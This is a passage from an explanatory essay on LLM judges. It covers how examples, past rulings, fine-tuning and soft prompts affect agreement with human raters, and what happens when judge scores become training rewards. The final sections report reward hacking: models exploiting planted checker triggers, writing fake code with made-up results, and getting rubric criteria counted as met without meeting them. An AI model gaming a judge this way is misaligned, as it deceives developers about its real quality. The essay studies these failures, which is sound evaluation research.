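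The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024. They scored the criteria in three ways: all in one reply, each in its own conversation, or each in its own conversation with three examples (high, medium and low) and any additional context available. The table shows how closely their essay rankings matched the human raters', measured by Kendall's tau and averaged over the criteria.

| Essay question and judge | All criteria in one reply | One criterion at a time | One at a time, with examples and context |
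|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Question 1, Llama | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Question 4, GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Question 4, Llama | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Question 6, GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Question 6, Llama | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The difference between the last two columns is the combined effect of the examples and the context, which can't be separated in this study. For GPT-4o, the effect was positive and statistically significant on all 13 criteria. For Llama, it was significantly positive on two and significantly negative on three. On question 1, GPT-4o with the additions did about as well as Llama did without them, so Llama may already have had whatever they supplied. Tau would not show whether the examples also made the judges' strictness more like the raters'.

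The original rubrics for the overall score came with 10 to 18 examples, which Huynh and colleagues cut to three. GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on question 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on question 4, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on question 6. The examples for questions 1 and 4 explained their scores, while those for question 6 did not. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores, which would fit Netflix's experience with raters' reasons. But question 6 also had a different kind of rubric, written for that question alone, so the explanations may not be the cause.

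On the instruction dataset, three examples raised tau for the overall score from 0.536 to 0.585 with GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 with Llama, though neither gain was statistically significant. On the yes-or-no questions, examples and context made almost no difference. Each instruction has its own list of questions, so the examples answered different questions from the ones the judge faced and were little help. Having the judge answer the questions one at a time mattered much more. GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 when it answered them separately and 0.167 when it answered them all in one reply, where it leaned heavily towards "yes".

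Splitting a rubric into separate criteria did not reliably improve GPT-4o's agreement with people, even though it makes each decision simpler. On question 1, which has a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more on four of the five criteria than on the overall score. On questions 4 and 6, which have simpler rubrics, it agreed with them more on the overall score than on most of the criteria. However, each figure compares GPT-4o with a different set of human scores, and people may have been less consistent on some criteria than on others.

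### Where examples added little

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of AI feedback, found that examples can make a judge worse. It had Google's PaLM 2 choose between pairs of outputs and counted how often the model chose the one people preferred. On summaries, it did so 76.1% of the time with no examples, 76.0% with one and 75.7% with two. More detailed instructions raised the rate to 77.4%, but adding eight examples to them lowered it to 69.8%. Examples also slightly lowered agreement with people on helpfulness, but on harmlessness two examples raised it from 69.4% to 72.1%.

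To check whether they had picked a bad example for the summaries, the researchers tried ten others, chosen at random, one at a time. The best of them only equalled the result with no example. The researchers suspect that PaLM 2 could already identify a good summary, so the examples were unhelpful or distracting.

Maia Polo and colleagues also found that a small set of human labels can help more when used to correct the judge's scores than when added to the prompt as examples. Their main method leaves the prompt unchanged and adjusts the scores afterwards. It uses the judge's probabilities for each score to place an item on a continuous scale of quality, then uses the human labels to estimate where on that scale people move from one score to the next, such as from a 3 to a 4. If the judge tends to give a 3 where people give a 4, the correction moves the boundary. Putting up to 80 labelled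 items in the prompt instead improved on the judge's raw scores only slightly, and by less than the correction did.

This is weak evidence against examples in general, because the team tried them with only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and one random split of the data. The simplest version of the correction only adjusts how strict the judge is, so it could not teach the repair company's judge the ruling on gas pipes, but an example might.

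### Rules or examples for labelling text

A more direct comparison of rules and examples comes from named entity recognition, the corpus annotation task of marking the names of things such as people, places or diseases in a text. *GuideNER* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had language models write concise summary guidelines for this task and put them in the prompt. The guidelines beat the best earlier methods while using shorter prompts, by 12.63 points of F1 on GENIA, a corpus of biology abstracts. A likely reason is that a handful of examples can show only a few of a corpus's conventions, while a guideline can state even a convention that matters in only one sentence in a hundred.

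With enough examples, that disadvantage should shrink. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave language models hundreds of labelled examples for the same kind of task. The models matched or beat BERT, an older and much smaller model trained on the full set of training labels. Hundreds of sentences will cover most of the common conventions but may miss a rare one. Marking names is a more definite task than judging helpfulness, so an AI judge of helpfulness might need more examples or gain less from them.

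Developers can give a judge both the manual and examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how chatbots refuse harmful requests. Their judge, GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode, was given a prompt adapted from the human coders' manual, plus 25 examples from the pilot rounds in which the team developed that manual. On 77 refusals, the judge's kappa with the gold labels was 0.93 for whether the chatbot apologised and 0.92 for whether it offered other help, but only 0.61 for whether it actually provided a substitute and 0.59 for whether it proposed something else as morally better. The two human coders, who wrote the paper, had an average kappa of 0.95 with each other on features of this kind. Even with the manual and the examples, the judge was well behind the coders on features that take some interpretation. These figures don't show how much the examples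 contributed.

### Past rulings as precedents

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used past decisions as precedents, as common-law courts do. They tested this method on decisions to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities and on ratings of how toxic posts are. They compared the toxicity ratings with the average ratings of two groups of people. For each new comment or post, a program retrieved the 15 most similar past cases. GPT-4 Turbo was shown each case separately, with its outcome, and decided whether it was relevant. The most common outcome among the relevant cases became the verdict. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also made decisions from the written rules alone.

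In four of the five groups, GPT-4 Turbo's decisions were 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate with past cases than with the written rules. Human participants using the same two procedures gained 16 to 23 points in the same groups. The human samples were small (only ten comments for r/Coronavirus), and a community's public rules are much less detailed than a rater's manual. But the moderators' decisions presumably reflected many unwritten norms, which past cases could convey.

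The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask who is at fault in a personal conflict. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor the human participants did measurably better with precedents there. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents help less because the subreddit's moderators tend to be lenient when a case is unclear.

The participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not measurably better than those of people who had only the written rules. The benefit came from counting the outcomes of the cases that participants had marked as relevant. So people could recognise a relevant precedent, but either reading it did little to improve their judgment or they preferred their own opinion. GPT-4 Turbo could not fit all 15 cases into one prompt, so the study can't show whether it would have learned more from reading them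 together. Current models can fit far more than 15.

At the repair company, the hard part would be deciding which past rulings apply. For the refusal to explain how to bleed a radiator, the closest ruling is probably the one on gas pipes, and a judge that followed it would give a 4 instead of a 2. A judge that reasons about danger might distinguish the two cases without help. The company could make this much easier by storing a second ruling, on a refusal to explain an easy job, so that a search finds both.

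Retrieval also makes it easier to keep up with changing rulings. A new ruling on video guides affects only answers similar enough for the program to retrieve it, so it is less likely to disturb other scores than an edit to the main prompt would be. But the store will still contain answers marked down under the old ruling, which may outnumber the new ones, and somebody has to remove or relabel them.

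### Earlier ratings of the same text

Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, studied past decisions that were as similar as possible to the new one. Researchers reuse the same collections of texts to test translation systems, so human ratings of earlier translations already exist. Professional raters mark the faulty words in a translation and say how serious each error is. When the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, assessed a new translation, its prompt contained one rater's ratings of other systems' translations of the same source text. For the 2023 collection, the prompt included 11 or 14 of these rated translations per text.

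The table shows how well the judge's marks matched those of the rater who had assessed the new translation. F1 here counts individual characters.

| Examples in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Various texts and raters | 0.35 |
| A different text, same rater | 0.27 |
| Same text, a different rater | 0.35 |
| Same text, same rater | 0.52 |

The best earlier model for this task, trained on human error marks, scored 0.34. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved greatly when given ratings of the same text.

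The judge did more than copy earlier marks. Finkelstein and colleagues built a simple program called Parrot that marked any words in the new translation that a rater had marked in an earlier one. On English to German, the program scored 0.28 and the judge 0.46. When the researchers removed from the examples every error that also occurred in the new translation, the judge still scored 0.38, compared with 0.31 when the examples came from various texts.

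The examples helped only when they came from the same rater and the same text. Ratings that the same person gave to other texts didn't help, though they should have if the examples conveyed the rater's general habits. The judge seems instead to have picked up what one rater thought of particular phrases in one text. For the repair company, the equivalent would be a record of how a rater scored earlier answers to the same question. Such a record could be very useful for the 300 questions that keep coming up, but much less useful for a new one.

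The judge also agreed with the rater more closely than a second professional did. On English to German, the judge's marks scored 0.46 against the first rater's, and the second professional's scored 0.35. This is a good result if the first rater sets the standard, but the judge would probably copy a local habit, such as the Leeds rule on recaps, just as closely.

On MT-Bench, the benchmark of chatbot answers, showing the judge ratings from the same question brought no significant improvement. With examples from other questions, the judge already agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. MT-Bench also did not have one person rate all the answers to a question, so the judge had no single rater to imitate.

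### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is how relevant the examples were. Finkelstein and colleagues used examples from the same source text, while the examples for the yes-or-no questions answered different questions. *AcademicEval* (2025) found a similar pattern in academic writing tasks. Long examples had mixed effects overall, but papers by an author's collaborators generally helped more than papers chosen at random. More examples also help only up to a point. In the translation study, gains stopped after 7 examples for English to German and 12 for Chinese to English, and adding examples from other texts slightly lowered the scores.

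The task and the model also matter, because an example helps only if it supplies something the judge lacks. PaLM 2 could probably already recognize a good summary, and Llama needed less help than GPT-4o on the first essay question. Stronger models should need fewer examples to judge ordinary quality, but they will still need them for arbitrary conventions. Nearly all the comparisons of prompts with and without examples used models from 2023 or 2024, so the size of the effect on current judges is uncertain.

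Wrong labels do more damage when there are few examples. If 10% of the company's past scores are wrong, the chance that at least one of three anchors has a wrong score is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That mistake would be in the prompt for every answer the judge scored. A majority vote among 15 precedents would be wrong only if at least eight of them were wrong, which would almost never happen if the mistakes were independent. Voting would not protect against mistakes that come from a habit the raters share.

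The order of the examples can also change the result. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier research in which reordering examples substantially affected classification tasks. A company can check this cheaply by running the judge with the same examples in several orders. If the scores vary more between orders than between repeated runs of one order, the company should not trust small differences between prompts.

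To test whether examples help its judge, the company could have the judge score edge cases with no examples, with random examples and with retrieved examples. It should also try giving the judge the retrieved answers without their scores. If the judge does just as well, it gained from seeing similar answers and not from the raters' decisions about them. The store of past decisions should exclude near-copies of the test answers unless the judge will also be given near-copies in real use. Otherwise the test would mostly measure how well the search finds near-copies.

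However well the search works, a company with 20,000 past ratings can fit only a small part of them in the judge's prompt at a time, and the judge carries nothing over from one answer to the next.

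## Training judges on human ratings

The company can train the judge on all 20,000 past ratings instead of showing it a few each time. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the scores the raters gave. The team lead doesn't have to put the difference between a 3 and a 4 into words, because the judge can learn it from the scores.

### How a judge learns from scores

When a language model gives a score, it first assigns a probability to each possible score. For one past rating, training reduces the quantity

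−log p(s | m, a)

where a is the answer, m is the instructions in the prompt, s is the score the raters gave, and p(s | m, a) is the probability that the judge assigns to that score. Suppose the judge reads the dripping-tap answer and assigns 0.7 to a 4 and only 0.1 to a 3. The gold label is 3, so the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. An algorithm then changes the model slightly to make a 3 more likely. If its probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. The algorithm repeats this for thousands of ratings.

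A judge can't learn why an answer deserved a 3 from that score alone. But a change to the judge that lowers the loss on many answers at once has to capture something they share, such as a penalty for steps in the wrong order. Even a convention that matters in only 1% of answers would affect about 200 of the company's ratings. Like a reward model, the judge learns whatever helps it predict the scores, including the raters' unwritten conventions and bad habits.

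A reward model, as used in RLHF, returns only a number. A fine-tuned judge is still a language model, so it can read a rubric and write out its reasons before it gives a score. Fine-tuning stores what the judge learns in the model's parameters, either by changing them or by adding a small set of new ones. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train an addition to the prompt, called a soft prompt. A language model turns each piece of text in its prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a soft prompt is a few extra vectors placed in front of the text. Training sets their values directly, so they need not correspond to any words.

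In exam scoring, fine-tuned models have often beaten stronger models that researchers only prompted. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Gayed, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from TOEFL, ETS's English test. Their best version had a weighted kappa of 0.78 with the human scores, well ahead of GPT-4 with a prompt alone. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) also holds that reasonable agreement with essay raters requires fine-tuning. TOEFL scores presumably reflect the training that ETS gives its raters, so the fine-tuned model may have picked up some of it. But much of the gain could come from matching the raters' strictness, which a few dozen scored essays can convey. GPT-4 is also a very old model now.

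### A manual or 32 vectors

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, compared written instructions with soft prompts. They used FairBotBench, a set of conversations between shoppers and chatbots. Three raters had scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, where 5 is always the best score. The researchers trained on 9,615 replies and tested on 1,941 others. They treated the rounded average of the three raters' scores as the correct answer.

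The judges were four open models, two Qwen and two Llama, with between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters. The team kept these parameters fixed and trained 32 vectors for each model and each quality. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the team trained about 131,000 numbers per quality, compared with the model's eight billion parameters.

Each model first scored the replies with a short rubric, then with the manual the raters had used. The manual improved agreement on toxicity for all four models. For Qwen 3.5 9B, alpha rose from −0.398 to 0.757. On bias and personalization, the manual improved agreement for some models but not others.

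An alpha well below zero means a judge disagrees with people more than expected by chance, which suggests a basic misunderstanding. The short rubric has judges rate a reply's toxicity from 1 to 5, but 5 means no toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have used the scale partly backwards, because reversing its scores raises its alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. The Qwen models gave mostly 1s and 2s. The manual explicitly states that 1 is the worst score and 5 the best, which may explain much of its effect on toxicity. The bias scale runs in the same direction, but the manual's effect there was mixed, so this clarification is probably not the whole explanation.

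Adding the trained vectors to the short rubric improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and quality. This also worked better than the manual. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B on toxicity show how much the size of the gain depends on the comparison:

| What the judge had | Alpha with the raters |
|---|---|
| Short rubric | −0.54 |
| Raters' manual | 0.64 |
| Short rubric and 32 trained vectors | 0.75 |
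| 32 trained vectors alone | 0.58 |

The vectors raised alpha by 1.29 over the short rubric but by only 0.11 over the manual. Most of the 1.29 gain came from correcting a judge that had misread the scale, which one clear sentence might also have done. The largest gains in the study have a similar explanation. The smallest Qwen model, for example, went from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias, but it initially gave nearly the same low scores to everything.

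The comparison with the manual is more informative, though it slightly favours the vectors. For each model and quality, Janusko and colleagues trained the vectors from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test replies. The manual also tells raters to consult examples when they are unsure, but the paper prints it without any, so the vectors may have added some information that the examples would have supplied. Nobody tested the vectors together with the manual.

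On all three qualities, Qwen 3.5 9B with its vectors agreed with the raters more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. The OpenAI models had only the short rubric, so they might have done better with the manual.

### Can vectors carry a standard without words?

Janusko and colleagues removed the rubric to find out whether the vectors had only been helping the model use it. The two larger models received the vectors, the conversation and, for bias and personalization, the customer's profile, with no written instructions on what to judge or how. Qwen 3.5 9B did slightly better than with the rubric, by 0.03 to 0.08 depending on the quality, but the team also changed how it read off the score, accepting only the digits 1 to 5, which may account for the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on all three qualities, and on toxicity it did worse with the vectors alone than with the manual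 alone.

The team tested random, untrained vectors to check whether any unusual vectors at the start of a prompt would stop a model from giving everything a 1. These sometimes improved on the worst baselines, so part of the gain over those baselines required no learning from raters. But trained vectors beat untrained ones in nearly every case.

The vectors might also have captured only the fact that most shop chatbots are polite and score 4 or 5 for toxicity. To test this, the team applied the toxicity vectors, without further training, to 940 texts with human toxicity scores from ToxiGen, a collection of texts about minority groups, many of them hateful. With the short rubric, three of the four models had a negative alpha. The vectors improved all four, and Qwen 3.5 9B reached 0.619. A judge that had only learned to give high scores could not have done this. Part of the improvement must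 again come from reading the scale in the right direction, and the team did not try the manual on these texts.

So at least one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, can pick up a rating standard without words. The 32 vectors conveyed what to judge, which way the scale ran and roughly where the raters drew their boundaries. It is less clear whether they carried anything that could not have been written down. Janusko and colleagues think the vectors mix the meaning of the task, the use of the scale and the raters' own policy, and say their experiments cannot separate these.

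The repair company could test, to some extent, whether trained vectors convey unwritten rulings or just change how strict the judge is. It would pick rulings that are missing from the manual, such as the one on gas pipes, and find new answers to which they apply. It would then compare a judge that has the manual with one that also has the vectors. If the vectors helped on these answers and made little difference elsewhere, they would have conveyed the rulings. If they helped equally everywhere, they probably just made the judge stricter or more lenient in the right places.

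### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

A judge can learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reason, as the company's new rater did on her first day. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for adverts for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first left out the name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3 cited the missing name and the excess length, and its reasons matched three of the experts' four points. None of o3-mini's reasons matched. It praised the emojis and gave the second answer credit for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

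Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that training on verdicts alone makes a judge's reasons worse. The share of human reasons that their judge also gave fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge had apparently learned to predict people's choices from superficial features, without checking details.

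Their remedy is to multiply two rewards. The first is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The second ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the judge gives more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. The judge therefore earns nothing if its verdict is wrong or if it gives none of the human reasons. With this reward, the share of human reasons the judge gave rose to 37%, and its accuracy on a benchmark of difficult comparisons was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the judge trained on verdicts alone. The team also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

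*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses raters' reasons to guide the judge's wording. A human rater has explained each choice in the data in a sentence or two. One model acts as both student and teacher. The student compares two answers in writing and reaches a verdict without seeing the explanation. The teacher has the explanation in its prompt and, at each point in the student's text, assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

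This matters most when the judge chooses its criteria. In one comparison of stories, the student assigned a probability of 0.83 to naming originality as a criterion. The rater had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher moved some of that probability to words such as "correctness". A reward based on the verdict would have depended only on whether the student's final choice was right.

The method worked best when the team skipped the 70% of positions where the explanation most increased the teacher's certainty. Hong and colleagues suggest that copying the teacher at those points mainly teaches the student particular phrases. The larger of two models scored 80.5% on chat comparisons with the full method, up from 74.1% with training on verdicts alone, and 79.2% on factual accuracy, up from 71.8%. On one set of maths comparisons, the full method lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 84.2%. This makes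 sense if explanations mainly teach a judge which considerations count, because those are rarely in doubt in maths.

The team also had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout contest. The picks of the judge trained on explanations beat a reference text 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the judge trained on verdicts, though another AI judge made these comparisons.

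This is a reason for the repair company to keep the adjudicator's note that the wrong order would soak the kitchen, as well as the score of 3. Hong and colleagues point out that the notes have to be specific. A judge would learn very little from a note like "the other answer was clearer".

### Do trained judges work on new material?

A fine-tuned judge may do well on answers like those it trained on and badly on others. Early results were discouraging, although many early judges were not trained on human ratings. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained an open model on 100,000 answers with written feedback and scores under 1,000 rubrics. Its scores correlated with human evaluators' scores about as well as GPT-4's did (0.897 against 0.882). But GPT-4 had produced the answers, feedback and scores, so Prometheus could learn to apply a rubric as GPT-4 would, not anything that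 only trained raters knew.

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained Google's FLAMe on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks. The input included instructions for each task, which followed the original raters' instructions where these were available. Versions of FLAMe beat GPT-4, Claude 3 and other prompted models on eight of 12 benchmarks, and the team had kept the tasks in 11 of the 12 out of training. The variety of training tasks seems to have helped the model learn to follow new instructions. Preparing each dataset took three to four hours, partly because the team had to ask the original researchers about ambiguities, which suggests that even published datasets depend on knowledge their documentation leaves out.

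Judges with narrower training did much worse. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested Prometheus and three similar models. Each did well on its own kind of test and poorly on the others'. When the worse of two answers was more fluent or detailed, all four did worse than chance at picking the better one. Two of them also seemed to ignore changes in their instructions, since their results stayed about the same when they were told to judge factual accuracy or toxicity instead of general quality. Huang and colleagues conclude that such models have become classifiers fitted to one task, though in their own results new instructions raised one judge's accuracy on a safety test from 72% to 87%. Three of the four judges had learned from labels by GPT models, so the study provides little evidence about judges trained on human ratings.

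Newer judges still have the problem to some degree. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, compared eight specialised judges with general models on four benchmarks. One general model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had a better average rank than any of the eight. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025), a small judge of charts did worse than its base model at judging captions for pictures of molecules. But Qian and colleagues also trained their own judge, which has only 14 billion parameters and ranked above all the general models they tested. Further training on 200 to 500 examples from related datasets raised its accuracy by 1 to 3.5 points on each benchmark.

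However, that judge's training method would be a poor way to teach unwritten conventions. Qian and colleagues had several models discuss 20,000 human-labeled comparisons, then trained the judge on only the roughly 8,500 discussions in which the models reached the same verdict as people. This filter removes faulty reasoning, but also every case in which people disagreed with the models because of something the models hadn't learned. If none of the models would give the gas-pipe answer a 4, the judge never trains on that rating.

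The answers that judges must rate also change over time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on maths answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer ones. Every judge became less accurate. Retraining on the newer answers recovered up to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity was part of the problem, though better models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. The correct verdict in this study depended on which answer was mathematically right, not on a standard that raters had learned, so the study does not show whether a judge would stop applying a convention such as the one on gas pipes when the answers change.

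A test can hide all this if it reuses training data. Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of the 1,553 validation comparisons in a popular dataset of human preferences were exact copies of training comparisons. A judge that had memorised those would appear to have learned the standard.

### A standard that nobody can read

Training also passes on the raters' habits. If all 20,000 ratings came from the Leeds office, the judge would learn to treat a closing recap as padding, along with everything the Leeds raters get right. The worry about training artifacts applies here too, but the habit is now in the model's parameters, where nobody can see it. The company could have outside experts re-score a sample before training, or use ratings from both offices and settle the disputed ones. Either would cost far less than rating everything again.

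Averaging ratings loses information too. Suppose three raters score an answer to the ambiguous question about moving a socket. Two think the question is about difficulty and give the answer a 5, and the third thinks it's about the law and gives it a 2. The average is 4, so a judge trained as in the FairBotBench study would learn a score that nobody gave. Removing such items also loses information. When Wang and colleagues built a test set of creative writing, they dropped every item on which their three raters disagreed, which left 207 of 350. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the test can't show how a judge handles the other 143 items.

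The company could instead train the judge on each rater's score separately. The loss for the socket answer is lowest when the judge assigns a probability of two thirds to a 5 and one third to a 2. The judge's probabilities then reflect the disagreement, and the company can send such answers to a person. If the team lead has already ruled on the question, the judge should learn the ruling.

What the judge has learned is harder to inspect or correct. An editor can delete the sentence about recaps from a manual, but nobody can find that rule among 131,000 numbers. Nobody can read a team lead's mind either, but she can explain her scores, and somebody can tell her if the policy changes. A judge that writes reasons can seem to explain itself too, but if it was trained on verdicts alone, its reasons may have little to do with the raters' reasons.

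The company can still test the judge by using pairs such as the two versions of the tap answer and checking whether the score changes as it should. A few hundred such pairs would give a rough list of the judge's rules, but the list would include only rules that somebody thought to test, and an unwritten habit is easy to overlook.

It may be better to keep the rules that are likely to change in the prompt, and use training for distinctions that are hard to state. This works only if the judge still follows its prompt after training. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric in each training example so that the judge learns to apply whichever one it is given. On a test set with human labels, the largest FairJudge model agreed with people 76.8% of the time, up from 69.6% for the model it was built from. But agreement on a fixed test set doesn't show that the judge's verdicts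 change when its rubric does. The repair company could test this by adding the limit on video guides to the prompt and checking that only the answers it affects score lower.

If the new sentence doesn't change the judge's scores, the company needs new ratings, but only for answers with videos, so it needs fewer than 20,000. A few hundred, as Qian and colleagues used, might be enough if the company chooses the examples for this purpose. A soft prompt makes the update easy, since the company can store one for each version of its policy and go back to an old one if necessary. But it has to train a new soft prompt for each model, whereas it can paste the same manual into any of them.

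Every such update also needs new ratings from people who know the new standard well enough to apply it. A company that dismissed its raters after training the judge on their work would have nobody to produce those ratings.

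## What happens when the judge's verdict is the reward

When a judge only monitors a chatbot, its mistakes do little more than distort a report, but when its scores are the reward in training, the chatbot changes in response to them, including the wrong ones. The damage then depends less on how often the judge is wrong than on whether its errors follow a pattern the chatbot can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

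A judge's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is good, and systematic if it depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a particular phrase.

Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad answers and fails 20% of good ones, at random. A good answer then passes 80% of the time and a bad one 10%. The judge may get any single answer wrong, but over thousands of answers the good ones still earn more on average. Their advantage shrinks from 1 to

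J = 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70

so the chatbot learns in the right direction, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that random errors mostly do just this. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% correct, compared with 75.9% without errors. Not every model is so robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

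A judge that hasn't learned an unwritten convention makes systematic errors. For example, the repair company's raters mark down answers that assume one type of fitting, though the manual doesn't tell them to. A judge that has only the manual may prefer such answers, because they are more direct than answers that first ask which type the user has. More ratings won't cancel this error, because it always favours the same kind of answer.

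Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on arithmetic, using a checker whose only errors were ones they had planted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
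| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly kept reasoning correctly, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, the reward no longer favored better answers. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write something like computer code, followed by a made-up result. The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much damage it did. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

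Some systematic errors never spread. If a phrase was rare at the start and tended to occur in wrong answers, the models usually stopped using it before they could learn that it earned a false reward. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and did almost as well as with a perfect checker.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

A developer can also use a judge without reinforcement learning, by generating several answers to a question and keeping the one the judge ranks highest. This is called best-of-n sampling. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers make an unchecked assumption about a fitting, and the judge wrongly ranks every such answer above all others. If the company generates 64 answers to a question, the chance that at least one makes such an assumption is

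1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

so the judge picks one for about 73% of questions. In an agreement table, the same error would cost only about two percentage points. If the company then trained the chatbot on the chosen answers, unchecked assumptions could go from rare to normal.

The 73% figure assumes that the 64 answers are independent and that an answer to any question has the same 2% chance of being faulty. If the faulty answers all came from a tenth of the questions, and made up a fifth of the answers to those questions, they would win almost every time on those questions and never on the rest, or about 10% of the time overall.

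It also assumes that the judge always puts these answers at the very top. Suppose it only moves them to a random place among the best tenth of the other answers. That range then contains 11.8% of all answers, of which 9.8% belong there and 2% are faulty, so a faulty answer wins about 2 / 11.8 = 17% of the time. Faulty answers also win less often if the judge's error is intermittent. If it overrates each one only half the time, and they never win otherwise, a faulty answer wins 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47% of the time. If it overrates them one time in ten, the figure is about 12%.

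If a judge mistakenly gave top rank to a random 2% of answers, it would also pick one of those answers for 73% of questions. But they would have nothing in common, so training on them would not teach the chatbot any particular bad habit. The company would mostly lose the benefit of choosing carefully.

### Reward overoptimization

The harder a developer selects for a flawed score, the more the flaws matter. With four answers per question instead of 64, the judge in the example would pick a faulty one only 8% of the time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as correct. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the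 smaller models to choose outputs or to train the model producing them, and scored the results with the large one.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the original model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α / 2β. Choosing from 64 answers gives a d of about 1.8, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

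Gao and colleagues also show that simple independent noise can't explain the fall. With such noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the measured one, but it would still rise. The fall must have had another cause, such as systematic errors or noise with more extreme values.

The smaller models made errors because they had learned the standard imperfectly. Their labels all came from one consistent source, so a missing manual or untrained raters could not have caused the errors. The repair company would face the same problem if it kept its raters and trained a reward model on their choices.

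### Models that exploit rubrics

More recent work gives the judge a checklist for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria per question, usually with a reference answer to work from, and GPT-4o-mini judged how well each answer met them. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one whose judge only gave a mark out of ten. Training with criteria written by doctors worked about as well (34.8%), but criteria written without reference answers did worse (32.0%). GPT-4o-mini also appears to have done the final marking, which may inflate the scores of models trained on its judgments, though the method also improved results on multiple-choice science questions.

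Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models exploit the judge in this kind of training. They again used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met and calculated what share all three models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was increasingly learning to get criteria counted as met without meeting them. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

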